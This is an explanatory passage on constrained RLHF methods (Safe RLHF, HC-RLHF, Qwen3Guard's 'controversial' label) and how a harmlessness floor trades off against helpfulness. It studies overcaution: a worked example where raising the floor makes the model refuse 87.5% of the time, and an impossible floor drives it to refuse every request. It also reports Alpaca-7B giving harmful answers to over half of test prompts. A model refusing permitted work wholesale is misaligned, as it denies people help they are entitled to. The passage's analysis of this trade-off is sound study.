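Someone has to choose the minimum standard, and the choice isn't purely technical. In Safe RLHF, the researchers chose the limit on the mean cost, while the annotators' guidelines determined what a cost of zero meant. Chittepu and colleagues let the user choose the threshold and the acceptable risk of error, and Han leaves the permitted rates to whoever operates the model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that methods like HC-RLHF let people state a requirement directly, such as a chance of harm of at most 5%, instead of tuning an abstract penalty. A requirement stated this way is easier for people outside the engineering team to discuss. However, HC-RLHF limits a mean cost rather than a chance of harm.

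Safety policies also differ on what counts as unsafe, which is why the Qwen team added the "controversial" label. In tests of the 4B classifier from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, counting controversial prompts as unsafe raised its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 75.3 to 90.9 on the Aegis data set, but lowered it from 80.2 to 67.9 on OpenAI's moderation data. A developer who uses a classifier's boundary as the minimum standard is therefore also choosing one of several disputed definitions of unsafe.

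The multiplier can help show how much a floor reduces helpfulness. In the refuse-or-comply example, $\lambda$ settles at 1.5, because each extra point of required harmlessness lowers mean helpfulness by 1.5 points. Raising the floor from 2 to 3.5 makes the model refuse 87.5% of the time and lowers mean helpfulness from 3 to 0.75. A floor of zero has no effect, because the model already meets it by always complying.

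An inaccurate harmlessness model can make even a moderate floor too strict. For example, a floor of zero on each answer would rule out the correct description of Silk Road, however helpful it was. Han's limit on refusals of benign requests guards against this, but a model that can't distinguish benign requests from harmful ones may not be able to meet both limits.

If no policy can meet the floor, the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps growing. In the same example, a floor of 5 is impossible because even constant refusal scores only 4. As $\lambda$ grows, the model ends up refusing every time, so an impossible floor has the same effect as putting harmlessness first. Capping the multiplier, as Han does at 10, stops the growth, but then the cap determines the result instead of the floor.

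HC-RLHF is more transparent about failure because it returns no model. It treats this outcome as safe and leaves the next step to the developer, who may go back to the base model. But the base model hasn't passed the test either. Alpaca-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to more than half of Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts.
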